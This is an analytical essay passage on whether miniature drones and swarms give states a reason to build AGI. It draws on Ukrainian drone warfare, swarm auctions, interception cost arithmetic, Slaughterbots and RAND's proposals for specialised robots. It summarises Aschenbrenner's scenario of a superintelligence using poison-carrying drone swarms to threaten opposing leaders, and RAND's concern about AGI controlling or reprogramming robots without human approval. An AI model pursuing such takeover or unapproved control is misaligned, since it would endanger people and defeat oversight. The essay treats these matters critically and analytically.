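Designers can reduce all these drawbacks by dividing the work. The onboard network would keep the aircraft stable and away from walls, while the offboard model would only choose where to go next. The camera on the PULP-DroNet board takes images of 320 by 240 pixels. Sending 18 uncompressed images a second would take about 11 million bits a second, but sending one every 10 seconds would average only about 61,000. The aircraft would then not need to transmit most of the time, and a delay of a second or two would do little harm if it could hover safely while it waited.

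This arrangement works well when difficult decisions are rare and can wait, but badly in a concrete basement with no signal or when an enemy starts jamming just as the aircraft meets something unfamiliar. The aircraft might then stop in front of a plastic curtain because its onboard network mistakes the curtain for a wall, and it would have no connection to the model that could recognise it.

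## Do miniature weapons and swarms give a reason to build AGI?

Very small machines and swarms give states good reasons to buy sensors, interceptors and narrow AI, but only a weak reason to build AGI. The argument for AGI is that small machines need general intelligence to operate, swarms need it to coordinate, and states need it to design smaller machines and weapons and to defend against them. The claim about design is the most plausible, but new designs also depend on factories, materials and tests.

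### Do small machines need general intelligence to operate?

Narrow AI can already steer aircraft too small to carry a large model. It is less clear whether narrow AI is good enough in a war, when an enemy cuts the link to the operator. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, although most of the drones there weigh kilograms, not grams.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has claimed that drones carry out about 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). One estimate is that they cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Neither figure shows how many of the drones steered themselves.

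Many Ukrainian drones steer themselves at the end of a flight, though people still choose most of the targets. The operator picks a target on the video feed, and the drone's software follows that target in the camera image. If the link to the operator fails, the software keeps steering the drone until it hits. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from the fighting for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this "target lock" to Business Insider, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg. He said Russian jamming often breaks the link, and a steep dive can break a drone's satellite connection. Some drones also navigate by comparing what they see with stored satellite maps.

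Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-guided strikes increased tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. In the ministry's trials, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres and find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. These are official claims, and a tenfold increase doesn't show how many strikes there were.

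In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software only compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the motors or control surfaces. It doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. Another expert warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Russia has similar problems. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute says automatic target recognition still makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*.

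If a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, a better camera and more training images may fix the problem, so advocates of AGI can't treat such errors as proof that drones need broader intelligence. Recognising that a tank's crew is trying to surrender does take broader judgement, but at present the safest way to supply it is to keep a person in contact with the drone.

Ukrainian forces keep contact with their fibre-optic drones through a thin glass cable that unwinds behind the aircraft and carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A 30-gram aircraft could not carry kilometres of cable, so it would still have to rely on a radio link or a simple onboard program.

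### Do swarms need general intelligence to coordinate?

The members of a swarm respond to one another, but they can do this with very simple rules. A hundred drones launched together are not necessarily a swarm, because each can follow a preprogrammed path, as in a drone light show.

In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds showed how to make simulated birds flock. Each bird kept a minimum distance from its neighbours, matched their speed and direction, and stayed close to the group. No bird led the flock or had information about its overall shape. Engineers have since used similar methods on real aircraft. In 2016 the Pentagon released 103 small Perdix drones from fighter jets. The drones flew in formation and adjusted when some dropped out. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest using only onboard sensors and computers.

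Swarms can divide up work by auction. Suppose drones A and B have to search two buildings, and each bids the number of seconds it needs to get there (the figures are invented):

| | Building 1 | Building 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 20 |
| Drone B | 15 | 90 |

If the software auctions building 1 first, A wins it with the lower bid. B then has to take building 2 and arrives after 90 seconds. If they swapped, both would arrive within 20 seconds. Better auctions therefore let drones trade tasks or bid for combinations of them. If A crashes, the software auctions its building again, and B takes it on after finishing its own. Neither drone needs information about a building's purpose to bid for it or take it over.

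The auction also cannot detect when a task no longer makes sense. Suppose a commander sends 50 drones to attack any armoured vehicle that crosses a bridge. While they are flying, the enemy unit surrenders and drives across under white flags. The drones will efficiently divide the vehicles among themselves and attack, because their rules include a description of the target but not the reason for the order.

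Someone at headquarters could fix this by sending a single new order to all 50 drones. A general-purpose model might help notice the change, but it wouldn't need to be on every drone. Jamming makes the problem harder. Designers could program the drones to turn back when they lose contact, but the swarm would then also abandon attacks that should have gone ahead. A commander who could not accept that loss would have a use for a machine with broader judgement. But the commander would need to trust it a great deal, because it would make its most important decisions when nobody could check them.

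American programmes put more visible effort into quantity than into this kind of judgement. The Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025, mainly tests and buys cheap drones that are destroyed when they attack. The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first competition, plans to buy about 60,000 after the second, and wants more than 200,000 by 2027, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Deliveries started slowly. In June, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had accepted the first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones.

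Officials say the drones improved quickly. All 11 models tested at long distance in the second competition flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of the drones in the first flew 10. Those are the Pentagon's own results, and long flights on a test range don't show that a drone would survive enemy defences. The winner of the long-range contest, Perennial Autonomy, makes the Hornet, one of the drones that use target lock in Ukraine.

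On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Korea Times reports that in his speech he listed "superintelligence", cheap computing and commercial manufacturing as causes of the spread of cheap, precise weapons. This gives little support to the AGI argument, because Hegseth was describing weapons that already exist, and Trump had ordered agencies the day before to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

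Hegseth's reasons for the command were mostly about buying and organisation. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he thinks war is changing faster than the Pentagon can buy equipment, and that he wants large numbers of cheap systems as well as a few advanced ones. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he drew a lesson from Ukraine that armed forces need a system built to adapt, by which he meant one where people do the adapting, as soldiers, engineers and companies learn from each other.

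### Do states need AGI to design smaller weapons?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a superintelligent power with billions of drones. He suggests that mosquito-sized drones carrying poison could perhaps kill every member of an opposing nation.

Another chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, explains how a state might get from automated AI research to such a force. AI systems invent the weapons and solve the software problems that hold robots back. At first they direct human workers in factories, but robots gradually replace the workers. Intelligence could do much more for some of these steps than for others:

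| Step | What intelligence could do | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the control software | Most of the work | Data from real flights |
| Designing the body and circuits | Much of the work | Prototypes, because simulators are less reliable for tiny aircraft |
| Finding better batteries and materials | Suggest what to try | Laboratory tests |
| Building the drones | Plan and run the factories | Machines, materials, chips and electricity |
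| Getting past enemy defences | Plan the attack | Transport, and trials against real sensors |

Aschenbrenner accepts that physical tests and the production of the first robots could cause a delay of a few years, but he doesn't expect a longer one. He argues that robotics is mainly a software problem because the hardware is well on its way to being solved. That may be reasonable for a human-sized robot, but it is much less convincing for a mosquito-sized drone, whose main problem is that its battery holds so little energy. Better software can't make the battery hold more, although an AGI might help chemists find a better one.

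Production would also take time. A billion drones is 5,000 times the American goal of 200,000, or about 12 doublings. A state making 200,000 a year would need about 12 years to reach a billion a year if its output doubled annually, and about four years if it doubled every four months. Aschenbrenner thinks the economy might double several times a year, so the shorter time fits his forecast, but no economy has ever grown that fast. Phone makers already sell more than a billion phones a year, so the quantity is not absurd. At 20 grams each, a billion drones would weigh 20,000 tonnes.

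He also suggests that much smaller swarms could give an early superintelligence a decisive advantage by threatening all opposing leaders and their families. That would take thousands of drones, which factories can already make. But a state could defend against this threat more easily, because it can protect the homes and offices of a few hundred leaders much more heavily than a whole country.

None of this shows that AGI is necessary. People designed the Black Hornet, the RoboBee and the Chinese mosquito-like drone without it, and they can improve on them with narrow design tools and general-purpose models. An AGI might find better designs much sooner, which would give a state some reason to want one. But if weapons this small and deadly are impossible without AGI, a world without AGI would not have to defend against them.

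### Do states need AGI to defend against swarms?

Defenders have to detect the drones and then stop them, and a large swarm can overwhelm even very good weapons. Suppose 100 drones attack a base that has 40 interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. If each interceptor goes after a different drone, the expected number destroyed is 40 × 0.9 = 36, so 64 get through. Changing the defences has very different effects (the figures are invented):

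| Defences | Drones that get through, on average |
|---|---|
| 40 interceptors, 90% success | 64 |
| 40 interceptors, 100% success | 60 |
| 80 interceptors, 90% success | 28 |
| 120 interceptors, 90% success, with repeat shots at drones that survive | fewer than 1 |
| The same 120 interceptors, but sensors detect only 80 drones | about 20 |

Perfect accuracy would stop only four more of the drones attacking the base, while 40 extra interceptors would stop 36 more. Once there are enough interceptors, detection becomes the main problem, because defenders can't intercept a drone they haven't detected. Detection is especially important for miniature aircraft, which radar can easily miss or mistake for birds.

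Real defences can do much worse than the example. Ukraine shot down 55 per cent of jet-powered drones, according to the headline figure in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). At that rate, 45 of 100 would get through. The figure is the share of drones destroyed, possibly after several attempts each, so it isn't directly comparable with the 90 per cent above. Zoria reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on making more such weapons, and President Zelensky says Russian internal documents show the plans for 2027.

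Cost can decide who wins a long contest of this kind. Suppose each drone costs $1,000, each interceptor costs $5,000 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the defender keeps firing until every drone is down. Stopping 100 drones takes about 111 interceptors on average, so the defender spends about $556,000 to stop an attack that cost $100,000. An interceptor that never missed would reduce the bill to $500,000, but a $1,000 interceptor with the same 90 per cent success rate would reduce it to about $111,000.

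Better judgement would help most if the attacker used decoys. Suppose only 30 of the 100 drones carry explosives. If the defender can't tell which, its 40 interceptors will destroy about 11 of the armed drones, and about 19 will get through. If it can tell, it can fire 30 interceptors at the armed drones first, then use the other ten on the few it missed, and stop nearly all of them.

A narrow system could tell armed drones from decoys if they flew differently or looked different on radar. An AGI might do better by combining small clues from sensors, intercepted messages and earlier attacks. But more intelligence wouldn't help if the decoys gave no clues, and a smarter attacker would try to make them identical to the armed drones.

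The Pentagon is buying large numbers of defences against drones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that the Pentagon said in November 2026 that it had sent more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and over 1,300 attack drones to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the department had also signed ten contracts worth up to $4.15 billion to protect important sites in the United States. These official figures don't measure how many drones the defences could stop.

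### "Slaughterbots" and attacks by small groups

The best-known warning about miniature weapons is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in 2017 to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the film, a salesman presents palm-sized drones that recognise a person's face and fire a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use them to kill politicians and student activists. The drones need only flight control and face recognition, which narrow AI can provide.

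Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, criticised the film in IEEE Spectrum. He thought it unlikely that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill civilians, or that terrorists could get large numbers of them and coordinate an attack on that scale. He also thought defenders would develop countermeasures, as they had against other weapons. Russell and three colleagues, including Aguirre, replied in the same magazine and defended the film's warning.

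Later events have partly supported both sides. In 2018 attackers in Caracas used two drones carrying explosives in an apparent attempt to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, who was unhurt. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a link to its operator, but the panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone while operating that way. No publicly known attack has used a swarm of palm-sized drones to hunt individuals by facial recognition.

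The closest parallel in some ways is Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025. Ukrainian agents hid drones in trucks and launched them close to Russian air bases. Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft and that some used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about half of those destroyed. The operation showed that cheap drones can do severe damage if they are launched close enough to their targets. But a state's intelligence service carried it out after long preparation, and a small group would find such an operation much harder.

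To prevent a smaller version of the film's attack, a city could restrict explosives and detonators, watch for suspicious bulk purchases of drones, and protect crowded events with sensors and jammers. An AGI might help investigators discover a plot, as it might with other kinds of terrorism. But the film's scenario doesn't make AGI necessary, because attackers with narrow AI would still need explosives, a launch site and a way past physical barriers.

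### RAND's case for specialised robots

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, similarly fear that machines could be misused, but they recommend keeping general intelligence out of most of them. They worry that an attacker could take control of millions of civilian robots, cars and drones through a single software update. In their most detailed example, hijacked machines carry explosives to oil and gas tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while self-driving vehicles block the roads that emergency services need.

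The more a robot can do, the more an attacker can do with it. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner might spy on a family or trip someone up, but a hacked humanoid could use any tool in the house. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want designers to favour specialised robots and to justify each additional ability. Their possible rules include:

- keeping AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots, cars and drones
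- stopping AGI from creating or installing that software without a person's approval
- blocking wireless signals except from authorised sources
- allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an approved charging station.

They are most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI. They suggest banning these robots in some sensitive places or regulating them carefully, and would ban the sale of armed, generally capable robots to civilians. Miniature aircraft already lack the computing power to run an AGI onboard, but an attacker could control them from a larger computer, which the limits on wireless signals are meant to prevent.

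Their plan leaves some room for AGI, since an AGI could help create the narrow software that runs on a robot. They also accept that restrictions would do some economic harm and would be hard to enforce, especially against people who build their own machines. Still, they see general intelligence in robots as a weakness that an enemy could exploit, whereas people who argue for AGI on security grounds see it as protection.

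Their proposals don't cover robots that an enemy state builds for war. A government could follow all their advice on delivery drones and household robots and still face a rival's swarm. To defend against the swarm, it would need a way to detect it and enough cheap interceptors.
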